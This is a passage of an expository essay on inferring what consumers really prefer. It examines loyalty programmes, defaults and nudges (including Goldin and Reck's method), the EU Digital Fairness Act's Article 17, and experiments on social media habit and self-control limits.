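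They also concluded that a liking that grows with purchase explained the pattern better than learning about a product or avoiding the effort of searching. So even a real effect of past purchases may work by changing what the shopper likes, and γ alone does not show whether she would endorse the result.

Estimates of state dependence are sensitive to how researchers treat the start of the data. Households have bought margarine for years before a panel begins, so the brand they last bought already reflects their tastes. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, showed that common shortcuts for handling this can bias these estimates by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5.

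State dependence means that buying a brand once makes a household more likely to buy it again. Hurricanes provide a test for it that does not depend on prices. People stock up on bottled water before a storm, shops run out, and some households have to buy a brand they would not normally choose. Levine and Seiler followed households through 14 hurricanes in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*. Buyers returned to their previous pattern immediately afterwards, and they could not reject the hypothesis of no state dependence. The usual method, which relies on price changes, did find an effect for bottled water.

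This is a good reason to distrust some of the older estimates. But water brands are very similar, and a shopper may learn less from a bottle bought in an emergency than from one she chose on an ordinary shopping trip. According to Levine and Seiler, the strength of state dependence matters for pricing, since a company whose customers are strongly influenced by their past purchases could win them with a temporary discount and keep them after raising its prices.

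### How much points hold frequent buyers

Points could create state dependence even among people whose tastes never change, because a purchase today makes the next one more valuable. Viard and Hartmann measured this at the golf course. Let W(c) be the advantage, in dollars, of buying a round today over not buying one, for a golfer with c credits. The switching cost is then

W(c) − W(0)

If the golfer has no stronger reason to buy with nine credits than he had with none, the credits are not holding him, however much he likes free golf.

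For somebody who plays every week, delay barely reduces the value of a credit. He will use his first credit in about 70 days, and at the researchers' illustrative discount rate it is worth 98.6% of its eventual value when he earns it. Somebody who plays twice a year has to wait about five years, so his first credit is worth only 70% when he earns it, and his last about 96%. The free round is therefore a much stronger incentive for him near the end than at the beginning.

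Viard and Hartmann fitted a model of this kind to 531 golfers' first year in the programme. The most frequent quarter of players bought more than two-thirds of the rounds and earned over 80% of the rewards. These players faced almost no switching cost and behaved as if the programme were a discount of about 10%, or $1.65 on a $16.50 round. Infrequent players could face a switching cost of about $2 when they were close to a reward and their credits were due to expire, but few got that close. The 331 golfers who earned no reward played fewer than four rounds on average.

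So the points had the least hold on the customers who looked most loyal. Part of their loyalty may have been to the low price, since the nearest competitor charged noticeably more. The model assumes that golfers look ahead and calculate sensibly, which the pre-stamped coffee cards give some reason to doubt. If frequent players also feel drawn to finish a card once they have started it, the model would underestimate the points' effect on them.

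### Airline status and other people's money

Airlines hold frequent customers by giving status to members who fly far enough in a calendar year, with benefits such as lounges and upgrades that last through the next. In *From Silver to Platinum*, Behrens, de Jong and van Ommeren (2021) separated the flights members took to gain status from the flights they took because they had it. Members near a threshold took extra flights in December to cross it, so comparing people just above the threshold at the end of the year with people just below it would mix the effect of having status with the keenness of those who chased it.

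The researchers found no sign of such chasing up to the end of November. They compared otherwise similar members on either side of a threshold at that date, whose chances of being upgraded differed. Higher status increased flights the following year by about 25% on average. They estimated the switching cost at 30–41% of the ticket price for the highest tier, 13–17% for the middle tier and 3–8% for the lowest.

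Despite these figures, platinum members may be staying willingly, because a flight with a lounge and a likely upgrade is a better flight. A rival airline could help to show why they stay by offering equivalent status to a random group of them. Those who switched would have been staying for the benefits, while those who remained probably liked something else about the airline or could not be bothered to change.

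Business travel makes loyalty harder to interpret because the employer pays and the traveller keeps the miles. Orhun, Guo and Hagemann, in *Reaching for Gold*, studied 3.5 million members of a large American airline's programme in 2010 and 2011. When members were close to the pace they needed for the lowest tier of status, the price they paid relative to other passengers on the same flight rose by about 8% on average. They also became more willing to choose the airline on routes where its competitors had more to offer. Both effects were weaker for members far behind or far ahead of the pace, and they reset when a new year of collecting began, which a growing fondness for the airline would not explain.

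The same person's willingness to pay rose more on business trips than on leisure trips. The researchers had to infer the purpose of each trip, but they attributed more than a third of the overall increase to bookings where the traveller was probably not paying. They estimated that companies would save at least 7% of their travel costs if travellers paid for themselves.

Purchase records in such cases can suggest a preference that nobody has. Suppose a traveller needs one more trip for gold status, which is worth $50 to him. His usual airline charges $480, and a rival charges $400 for an equally good flight. If he were paying, he would take the cheaper flight, because the status is worth less to him than the $80 difference. When his employer pays, he takes the more expensive one, and the airline records a customer willing to pay $80 extra. His employer gets nothing for that extra money.

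### When the company changes the terms

Companies often change what points are worth, and each change is a possible natural experiment. From 13 February 2023, Starbucks required twice as many points for a free hot coffee (Fortune, 2023). Qantas raised the number of points needed for several reward flights in 2025, according to The Wise Marketer's *When Loyalty Points Stop Acting Like Money*. Starbucks changed its programme again in 2026, and EMARKETER lists fewer points per dollar for app users and higher thresholds for rewards among the changes.

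A price rise of this kind gives customers less reason to return, both because their saved points are worth less and because the next reward is further away. If a free coffee goes from 50 points to 100, a customer with 45 points who was one visit away is now less than halfway there. A company could separate the two effects by letting a random half of its customers spend their saved points at the old prices. If both halves cut back equally, the saved points had not been bringing anyone back.

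Anger also affects what people do. *Dunkin’ policy change cost this customer $260 worth of free coffee* describes a man who lost his points and now makes his coffee at home. He may have been going to Dunkin' for the points, or he may have liked the coffee and left because he felt cheated.

Starbucks's latest overhaul offers a better way to measure the effect of status itself. According to PYMNTS's *Starbucks Rewards Backlash Highlights Retail’s Shift Away From Points-Based Loyalty*, the company sorted members into Green, Gold and Reserve tiers by the points they had collected in 2025. If customers did not know the thresholds while they were collecting, they could not have bought extra coffee to cross one. Comparing members just above the Gold threshold with those just below it would then avoid the problem that December flights caused for Behrens and colleagues. Starbucks has the data for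 this comparison, but the trade press has mostly covered the new terms and the complaints.

### Is a discount manipulation?

Loyalty programmes are arguably not manipulative, because customers know what they are getting. The business professors writing in Fortune describe the programmes as "a form of rebate to regulars", and the frequent golfers treated theirs much like one. A lower price is a real reason to buy. If manipulation must be hidden, an advertised free coffee is not manipulative. Noggle's account requires a particular kind of mistake, and a customer who works out that the coffee saves her 9% and buys accordingly has not made it.

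In Li and Viard's model (*Profitability of Frequency Reward Programs*, 2017), a reward programme can outperform plain pricing only under specific conditions, such as new products or markets, purchases that a third party pays for, and credits that expire. If most programmes don't meet these conditions, either companies are wasting money or customers respond to rewards in ways the model leaves out, such as hurrying to fill a pre-stamped card.

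The rebate may also cost drivers more than they realise. Federico Rossi and Pradeep Chintagunta studied two Italian petrol chains whose programmes had fixed end dates. Chicago Booth Review's *When Loyalty Programs Are Bad for Consumers* (2022) reports that the chains raised their prices as the end approached, and that their competitors did too. Drivers who knew exactly how many points they needed might not have known they were paying more for petrol while collecting them, and drivers who collected no points could also pay more.

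Customers cannot know what their points will be worth later. In 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that common complaints about credit-card rewards involved unexpected conditions, points that lost value or disappeared, and trouble redeeming them. Even if the terms allow such changes, a customer who agrees today to make purchases over the next six months in return for a reward is relying on a value that the company can change in the fifth month. Changing it looks more like breaking a promise than manipulation, because the company lets her down without necessarily interfering with how she decides.

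The two free stamps are a stronger candidate for manipulation than the discount. They give the customer no reason to buy coffee that the blank card does not, so on Klenk's account a café that prints them only because they work is openly manipulating its customers. Whether the customers are making a mistake is less clear, because some may simply enjoy a card that is already started. The café could tell a random half of them that both cards require ten purchases. If those customers no longer hurried to fill the pre-stamped card, the stamps had worked because customers misunderstood them. If they hurried just as much, the café would still have to find out whether they enjoyed working towards the reward or wished they could ignore the stamps.

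## Defaults and nudges: finding a preference when the choice depends on its presentation

The two free stamps on a coffee card changed what customers did without changing the deal, and defaults can do the same. Suppose a language app lets each new learner choose whether to have a streak counter. In this invented example, 80% of learners keep the counter when it is on by default, but only 35% turn it on when it is off by default. Both groups have the same two options and can switch with a few taps. A company that tried only one version would conclude either that most learners want streaks or that most do not, depending on which default it used.

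Economists use the word "frame" for a feature of how options are presented, such as a default or the order of a list, that changes what people choose without changing the options. If someone chooses differently under two frames, neither choice alone reveals their preference.

### Consistent choosers

Economists usually assume that people choose what they prefer. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, keep this assumption only for consistent choosers, who would pick the same option under every frame. Their method, which appeared in the Journal of Political Economy in 2020, works even if each person sees only one frame. For the streak counter, it needs four assumptions:

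1. The default does not affect whether a learner would rather end up with a counter or without one.
2. The default a learner gets is unrelated to what she would choose under either default. Assigning defaults at random guarantees this.
3. A learner who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
4. The default pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, so nobody would turn the counter on when it starts off but turn it off when it starts on.

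Under these assumptions, anyone who acts against the default must be a consistent chooser. A learner who turns the counter on when it is off by default would also have kept it if it had been on by default. So 35% of learners always want the counter. By the same reasoning, the 20% who turn it off when it is on by default never want it.

| Group | Counter starts on | Counter starts off | Share of learners |
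|---|---|---|---|
| Always want it | Keep it | Turn it on | 35% |
| Never want it | Turn it off | Leave it off | 20% |
| Follow the default | Keep it | Leave it off | 45% |

Let Y₁ be the share who have the counter when it starts on, and Y₀ the share who have it when it starts off. The share of consistent choosers who want it is

Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.20) = 0.64

The choices of the other 45% show nothing about what they prefer. If q is the share of these followers who would rather have the counter, then the share of all learners who want it is

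0.35 + 0.45q

The share of learners who want the counter is 35% if none of those who follow the default want it, and 80% if all of them do. Most learners want it only if more than a third of these followers do. Averaging the results from the two defaults gives 57.5%, which is correct only if exactly half the followers want the counter.

### When the assumptions fail

The first assumption is reasonable for a learner who has just installed the app. It is much less reasonable on day 300, when switching the counter off would erase something she has built up, so researchers should run the test on new accounts. The assumption would also fail if learners took the default as advice from people who know how to teach languages, since they might then want the counter because it was on.

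The fourth assumption rules out contrarians, who reject whatever the company has picked for them. Suppose the 20% of learners who turned the counter off were all contrarians. They would have turned it on if it had started off, so they would make up 20 points of the 35% who turned it on. Only 15% of learners would then choose the counter under either default, and 65% would follow the default. The share of all learners who want the counter could be anywhere from 15% to 100%, because the preferences of the contrarians and the followers would be unknown.

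With contrarians, an option can win a majority under both defaults even though most people don't prefer it. If 55% of people choose an option when it is off by default and 70% when it is on, as few as 25% may prefer it. This is an extreme case, and few people are likely to be contrarians about a streak counter. Contrarians also affect the 64% figure for consistent choosers less than the range for everyone. They add equally to both sides of the calculation, which pulls the result towards 50%, so without the fourth assumption the true share is at least 64%.

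The third assumption can fail if people make the same mistake under both defaults. A learner who thinks that a 300-day streak will make her fluent would want the counter either way, and so would one whose points have replaced her original reason for learning. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this limit. Their method removes only the effect of the frame that researchers vary, so a designer may still have engineered a consistent chooser's preference by means other than the default.

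### Narrowing the range

To narrow the range between 35% and 80%, researchers need to know how followers differ from consistent choosers. One approach is to compare people who are similar in other respects. Suppose half the learners have studied a language before and half have not, and 80% of each group keep the counter when it starts on. When it starts off, 50% of the experienced learners turn it on, but only 20% of the beginners do. Among consistent choosers, 71% of the experienced learners (50/70) and 50% of the beginners (20/40) want the counter. If followers want what consistent choosers with the same experience want, about 61% of all learners want the counter. That is slightly below the 64% among all consistent choosers, because beginners are less keen on the counter and more likely to follow the default.

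Researchers can also change how readily people follow the default. Goldin and Reck use the term "decision quality instrument" for anything that does this without changing what people want. For example, the app could show the setting on the home screen for a random half of learners and leave it deep in a menu for the rest. Suppose the original 80% and 35% come from the buried setting. Suppose also that with the prominent setting, 72% keep the counter when it starts on and 42% turn it on when it starts off.

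The prominent setting has turned 15% of learners from followers into consistent choosers. Of those 15 percentage points, seven now turn the counter on and eight turn it off, so 47% of this group want it. The range for all learners also shrinks, to between 42% and 72%. But the 30% of learners who are still followers may differ from those who changed. And if the setting's place on the home screen made the counter look more attractive, the prominent setting was not a valid instrument.

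### A pension plan with two defaults

Goldin and Reck tested the method on the records of a large American health-care and insurance company. Until April 1998 new employees had to sign up to join its pension plan. After that the company enrolled them unless they opted out. Under both policies it added 50 cents for every dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of salary, yet enrolment rose from 49.1% to 85.9%.

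The company did not assign the defaults at random, but employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics. Those whom the company had not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the new default rate, which is some evidence that employees did not take the default as advice. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of these preferred to enrol.

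What one can infer about all employees depends on how much more one is willing to assume.

| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The first three only | 35.0% to 100% |
| All four | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and followers are no keener on enrolling than consistent choosers | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| All four, and followers want what consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race want | 75.0% |
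| Employees act against the default only when they have enough to gain | 69.2% |

The third row has some support in the data, because groups with more consistent choosers also contained more people who preferred to enrol. The last two rows give similar totals but differ more in the share of followers who prefer to enrol, which is about 71% in one and 56% in the other. Both estimates depend on untested claims about why people stay with a default.

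Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most consistent choosers preferred not to enrol. They may have had good reason to turn down the company's contributions, because employees could keep them only if they stayed for two years, and the groups least keen to enrol were also the most likely to leave before then. Some may instead have given too little weight to the future, in which case even their consistent choices would not match their preferences.

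### Better off by whose judgement?

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend using defaults and similar features of how a choice is presented to improve people's decisions. They call such a feature a nudge if it changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives. A nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", a condition meant to stop designers from imposing their own tastes.

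The standard works well when a person already has a clear preference and the nudge helps her act on it, as a satnav helps a driver reach an address she has chosen. It works less well for the 45% who follow the default. A learner who starts with a counter may be glad to have it a month later, but might have been just as happy without one. Sunstein accepted in a 2018 article that when people would be content with the results of either nudge, the standard does not pick out one of them. This is a version of the problem with Elster's fox, whose satisfaction depends on what he can get.

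Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a more basic objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They use "preference purification" to describe economists' attempts to work out what people would choose if they reasoned correctly. This approach treats a person as a rational agent with stable preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that makes mistakes. Infante and his colleagues see no good psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

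They illustrate this with a cafeteria, where customers are more likely to take whatever is at the front of the display. A customer with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control might still want the cake more when he sees it first, because seeing it makes him feel like eating cake. His choice depends on the display even though he has made no error, and there may be no further fact about whether he really prefers cake.

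If they are right, q may have no true value, however precisely it is estimated, because some of the 45% may have no view about streak counters until the app gives them one. Goldin and Reck allow for this possibility. Anyone who thinks that followers have no relevant preference can use only the 64% figure for consistent choosers, which does not depend on purifying preferences. The objection applies to extending that figure to everybody else.

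The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues that economists can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. In his view, asking what someone would prefer if she were not confused provides evidence about what is good for her. This is convincing when the mistake is easy to identify, as when a learner did not know that the counter could be turned off. It helps less with the cake, where nobody can point to a mistake.

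In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, many changed the choices to fit it. So at least some inconsistencies are mistakes by people's own standards. But a lottery has odds and prizes to reason about. If a learner kept one counter and did without another, it is not obvious what she would be correcting.

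Researchers could find out by giving the same learners each default in random order, and then showing those who followed both defaults what they had done. If most settled on the same answer whichever default came first, they probably had a preference that the defaults had been hiding. If they tended to side with the most recent default, or didn't care, Infante and colleagues' view would look more plausible.

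Sugden would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people than by how well they satisfy preferences. By this standard, the two versions of the app are equally good if switching is equally easy in both. This avoids guessing at anyone's inner preferences, but it gives a company little guidance about which default to use. People also benefit little from an opportunity they never notice.

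### Telling people about the default

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) tested whether defaults still work when people are told about them. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, which records the medical care a person wants if she becomes too ill to say. The form's default favoured either prolonging life or keeping the patient comfortable. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose and others afterwards, then let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced their choices, which suggests that defaults don't depend entirely on going unnoticed.

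The decision was hypothetical, so participants had nothing to lose by leaving the default in place. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) used real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* They set a default contribution to reducing carbon emissions and told some participants that it might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. The default raised contributions, and none of these disclosures significantly changed its effect.

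If manipulation must be hidden, disclosing a default makes it harder to call manipulative, but it doesn't show that the people who follow the default want the result. They may have no strong preference, take the default as a recommendation, or know about its influence but not how to correct for it. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar found evidence for the last explanation. Disclosure made defaults seem fairer but did little to weaken their effect, whereas prompting people to spell out their preferences did weaken it.

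Before showing new learners the setting for counting days, a language app could ask a random half of them what they hope to get from the app and whether counting days would help. If fewer of these learners followed the default than those who weren't asked, the questions would have worked as a decision quality instrument. But asking about counting days can also suggest an answer.

### What people would pay for a nudge

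A nudge can change behaviour as intended and still make people worse off. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler (2019) studied home energy reports, which compare a household's energy use with that of its neighbours. Companies usually judge these reports by how much energy they save. Allcott and Kessler sent households some reports, then asked them to make real choices between further reports and various sums of money. The choices also let a household show that it would give up money to stop the reports.

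Most households valued the reports, but roughly a third did not want any more even for free. On average, households valued the reports at less than the money they saved on energy. The difference reflects drawbacks that don't appear on an energy bill, such as the trouble of turning down the heating or the discomfort of hearing that the neighbours do better. Overall the programme was still worth having, but ignoring these drawbacks would have overstated its benefits by a factor of five. Allcott and Kessler calculated that sending reports only to the households likely to benefit most would more than double the gains.

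In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Luigi Butera and colleagues (2022) put a monetary value on something closer to a leaderboard. Members of a YMCA, a chain of community gyms, took part in a programme that could reveal their attendance to the other participants. For each number of visits they might make, members stated how much they would pay to have their attendance revealed or kept private, and some of these choices were carried out.

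Public recognition made people exercise more. Frequent visitors to the gym gained from the recognition, but infrequent visitors would have paid to avoid it. A gym that looked only at attendance would have counted extra visits from both groups as successes, even though some came from people trying to escape embarrassment that the programme had created.

The same method could measure how much a streak counter is worth to learners who follow the default. Two such learners look identical in the app's records even if one would pay $3 a month to keep the counter and the other would pay $3 a month to remove it. If most of these learners would pay almost nothing either way, the choice of default would matter little to them. Having had a counter may raise the amount a learner would pay for it, so researchers would have to compare learners who started with it on with those who started with it off.

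### How large are nudge effects?

Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and estimated that nudges change behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations on average. They also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied in the same journal, in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, that correcting for this bias reduced the average to 0.04, which is close to zero.

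In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the publication bias in nudge research by obtaining the full records of two large American organisations that test nudges for governments. Across 126 trials, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed much of the gap to publication bias, which had exaggerated the effects of nudges in the published literature.

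We can learn little about defaults from these averages, because they also cover reminders, redesigned letters and information about other people's behaviour, and the government trials hardly used defaults. Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults, and found evidence against an average effect for the other groups. In a separate review of 58 default studies, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) estimated an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with wide variation between studies. Much of that evidence also came from published studies, so publication bias may have inflated the estimate.

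The pension default raised enrolment by 36.8 points in a company's own records, and the generally disappointing results of nudges are not a reason to dismiss that effect. For a streak counter, the difference between 80% and 35% in that app matters more than the average effect of other nudges. A smaller difference would make preferences easier to measure. If 60% kept the counter when it started on and 50% turned it on when it started off, only 10% of learners would be followers, and between 50% and 60% of all learners would want it.

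### Article 17 and the off switch

Article 17 of the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act applies to features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) says Article 17 recognises that these features can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Article 17 largely requires companies to provide an off switch. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the act and a separate proposal on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

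*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could therefore apply to a design that keeps someone scrolling even if she buys nothing. A breach of the new rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

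The Commission considered having companies turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission's impact assessment rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes the commissioner responsible, Michael McGrath, describing the act's aim as "more choice and control for consumers".

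Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), the campaign group that had asked for the stricter rule. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposed that features rewarding users for spending time or money should stay off until users explicitly choose to turn them on. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that enjoying a service is weak evidence that people want companies to keep testing ways to hold them online for longer than they intended. She also fears that companies could use an off switch to defend designs that other parts of the act would forbid.

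Industry groups object from the opposite position. On the day the act appeared, the trade association CCIA said it duplicated existing rules (Peters, 2026, in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission's Recent Pledge*). In its response to the Commission's consultation, CCIA Europe (2025) had asked the Commission to recognise the value of personalisation to consumers.

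Both sides can find support in the consultation, which drew more than 7,500 participants. According to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*, 78% of respondents wanted addictive features off automatically on minors' accounts, and 58% wanted them off for everyone unless users turned them on. Domínguez de Olazábal gives the 58% as a share of only those respondents who supported EU action on addictive design. Either way, respondents probably care more about the subject than most users do. A person can also want these features off by default and still intend to turn them on.

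Of the Commission's two reported reasons, disruption to business models harms companies but isn't evidence of what users want. The other, consumers' experience, is relevant because some people who like autoplay would never find the setting to turn it on. The number of such people depends on q, which can't be measured only from how many users turn the feature off. If 80% of users leave a feature on, at least 20% do not want it. But unless we know how many would turn it on if it were off by default, the share who do want it could be anything from zero to 80%, so a company can't cite the 80% as proof of satisfaction.

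Even if we knew q, we would also need to know how much each kind of mismatch costs learners to choose the better default. Suppose that 40% of the followers in the streak example want the counter. If it is on by default, 27 in every 100 learners have a counter they don't want. If it is off by default, 18 in every 100 lack one they would like. If an unwanted counter costs a learner $1 a month and a missing one costs $2, the monthly loss per 100 learners is $27 with the counter on by default and $36 with it off, so on is better. If an unwanted counter instead costs $3 because it keeps people up at night, the loss is $81 with it on and still $36 with it off, so off is better. The case for EDRi's rule is therefore strongest for features that seriously harm the people who don't want them, even if those people are a minority.

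Companies could instead make each user choose at the start, with neither option already selected. In another study of pension plans, Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009) found that requiring new employees to decide raised enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with leaving them to sign up on their own. Evidently many people who would have stayed with the default did want to enrol. But choosing a pension once is very different from answering a question about every feature of every app. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switches to cookie banners, which companies made so hard to get through that users blamed the privacy rules. However, Sibony and colleagues note that the proposal bans interface designs that undermine compliance with the new rules. Regulators could check whether a switch is easy enough to use by moving it to the home screen for a random group of users and measuring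 how many more turn the feature off.

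## Use that people would rather limit: self-control, habit and social pressure

An off switch suits someone who wants to be rid of a feature now. It is less useful to someone who decides in the morning to avoid videos that evening but expects to change her mind by then, because she can switch the feature back on. She may prefer a commitment device, which is a limit people place on their own later choices, such as a phone setting that blocks an app after 30 minutes and can't be changed until the next day. If many people choose such limits and keep them, some of their use without them is probably not what they want.

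### Habit, temptation and naivety

Economists who study addiction divide it into parts they can measure separately. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, define habit formation as an effect of today's use on tomorrow's demand. People have a self-control problem if they use more of something than they would have chosen in advance. They are naive about the problem if they underestimate how much they will give in to it.

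| Part | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Habit formation | A temporary payment to use less still reduces use after it ends |
| Planning for the habit | People who know the payment is coming cut back before it starts |
| A self-control problem they know about | They limit their own later use, or give up money to be able to |
| Naivety | They repeatedly use more than they predicted |

Habit formation makes self-control problems worse, because someone who gives in to temptation today will also want more tomorrow. Habit formation by itself need not be a problem, since a pianist may want to play more as she gets better. Measuring demand for limits can miss the worst cases, because people who are completely naive about their self-control problems see no need for limits.

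### An experiment with 2,000 phones

In spring 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an Android app that recorded which apps they used and for how long. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for 153 minutes a day.

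The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. During those weeks, this group used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less per day than the control group. They still used them 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

These participants knew about the payment three weeks before it began. In that time they cut their use by only about five minutes a day, mostly in the first half, whereas people preparing for the payment should have cut back most just before it began. Yet they predicted quite accurately that the payment's effect would last. They apparently knew their use was habit-forming but did not act on this knowledge.

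The lasting reduction is consistent with habit formation but does not show how the habit works. Some participants may have lost touch with online friends, and others may have found that they did not miss the apps.

The researchers also let a random 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and most people who reached a limit could extend it, many only after a wait. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 89% at some point set ones strict enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About 12 of those minutes went to other apps on the same phone, where people were less likely to have set limits.

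Participants also predicted their own use and could earn a small reward for accuracy. Those with neither payments nor limits were only slightly naive about their future use. They used the apps about six minutes a day more than they had predicted, an error of 4%, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average.

The effects of the payments and limits come from comparing randomly assigned groups, and the prediction errors come from comparing forecasts with phone records, so none of these results depends on an economic model.

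### How the model reaches 31%

Allcott and colleagues also estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, but this estimate depends on a model. The model treats temptation as an extra pull that people feel when they have the phone in hand but do not count as a benefit when they plan ahead. It assumes that the limits removed this pull completely, so it treats the reduction in use over the first three weeks, 24.3 minutes a day, as the immediate effect of temptation.

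The model then adds the effect of habit, which it estimates from how quickly the payment's effect faded. An extra minute of use a day in one three-week period directly adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after that, and smaller amounts later, for a total of 0.49. Those additional minutes strengthen the habit too. If temptation continues for long enough, its full effect is

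24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

and 48 minutes is 31% of the original 153.

About half of this estimate therefore comes from habits building up over a longer period than the experiment covered. Without that contribution, the estimate would be about 16%. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits.

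The true figure could also be higher than 31%. People could extend most of the limits, so the limits probably left some temptation in place. Most of the researchers' alternative assumptions gave larger estimates, as did giving more weight to the kinds of people under-represented in the sample.

### What the 2026 policy brief adds

In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) keep the 31% estimate but emphasise how much people differ. They estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. At the start of the study, about 42% said they did not want to change how much they used their phones.

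The brief also compares the cost of the unwanted use with the value of social media as a whole. In the model, a charge of $1.09 an hour would bring people's use down to what they would have chosen in advance. The most tempting minutes are therefore a loss of up to $1.09 an hour by the person's own earlier standard, while others are close to break-even, so the average loss is about half that. For 24.3 minutes a day, this comes to

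(24.3 / 60) × $1.09 / 2 ≈ $0.22 a day

or $4.62 over three weeks. Across 254 million American users, the total is roughly $20 billion a year. But other estimates put the value that American users get from a single platform at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. People can overuse a service and still be much better off with it than without it.

The data are getting old. Short videos have become far more popular since 2020, and TikTok was not one of the six apps. The results were similar for participants under 30, but the study included nobody under 18, the group most of the policy debate is about.

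The brief's most useful addition is its distinction between addictive and merely engaging features. Both increase the time people spend, but users choosing in advance would rather not have an addictive feature, whereas an engaging one makes them want to allow themselves more time. A company can't distinguish the two by measuring viewing time alone, but it could ask a random group of users each morning whether they want autoplay that evening, and then do as they ask.

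Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require apps to prompt people to set limits, or to set a default limit that people can change. Many people may want limits but never look for one, since only about 5% of the study's participants already used an app to limit their phone use. A default limit would make it harder to tell who wants one, because people might keep it only because it is the default.

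### Does wanting a limit mean not wanting the use?

Participants may have set limits because they thought the researchers wanted them to, an effect known as experimenter demand. The surveys asked people how much time they would ideally spend on each app and then encouraged them to set limits to match. Other researchers have found that people sometimes sign up for commitment contracts for the same reason or because they are confused.

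Allcott and colleagues reply that participants kept their limits for weeks, and that those who set strict limits also tended to report more signs of addiction. The persistence is stronger evidence, since the limits were still reducing use six weeks after the last survey. On average, participants chose to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because only 0.2% of people in the study were selected to have such choices carried out. An answer meant to please the researchers was therefore unlikely to cost participants anything, yet about 42% still would not give up any money.

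People also overrode their limits. The limits they set across all apps would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes, mostly because people gave themselves extra time. Some of these extensions were probably lapses, but others may have been sensible, as when someone reaches her limit halfway through arranging to meet a friend.

A delay can help to separate temptation from a considered preference. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied whether people could extend a limit at once, after two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all. If temptation passes quickly, people who have to wait will decide in a calmer state. Someone who still wants to continue after 20 minutes probably has a better reason than a passing urge, but someone who gives up may only have found the wait annoying. The researchers were still working on this comparison when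 they published the brief.

The economists' definition of a self-control problem gives what a person plans priority over what she wants when she acts. Their model assumes that the pull she feels with the phone in her hand is temptation, so the experiment cannot test whether her plan was wrong, even if nobody overrides the limits.

A plan made at breakfast to limit phone use that night deserves some trust, because the planner can give tomorrow's tiredness its proper weight without being distracted by the screen. But she doesn't know how the evening will go, and she may underestimate how lonely she will be. She may also have absorbed a general disapproval of phones that doesn't fit her own experience. Similarly, someone who plans to read philosophy on holiday but spends the week swimming has not necessarily acted against her real preferences.

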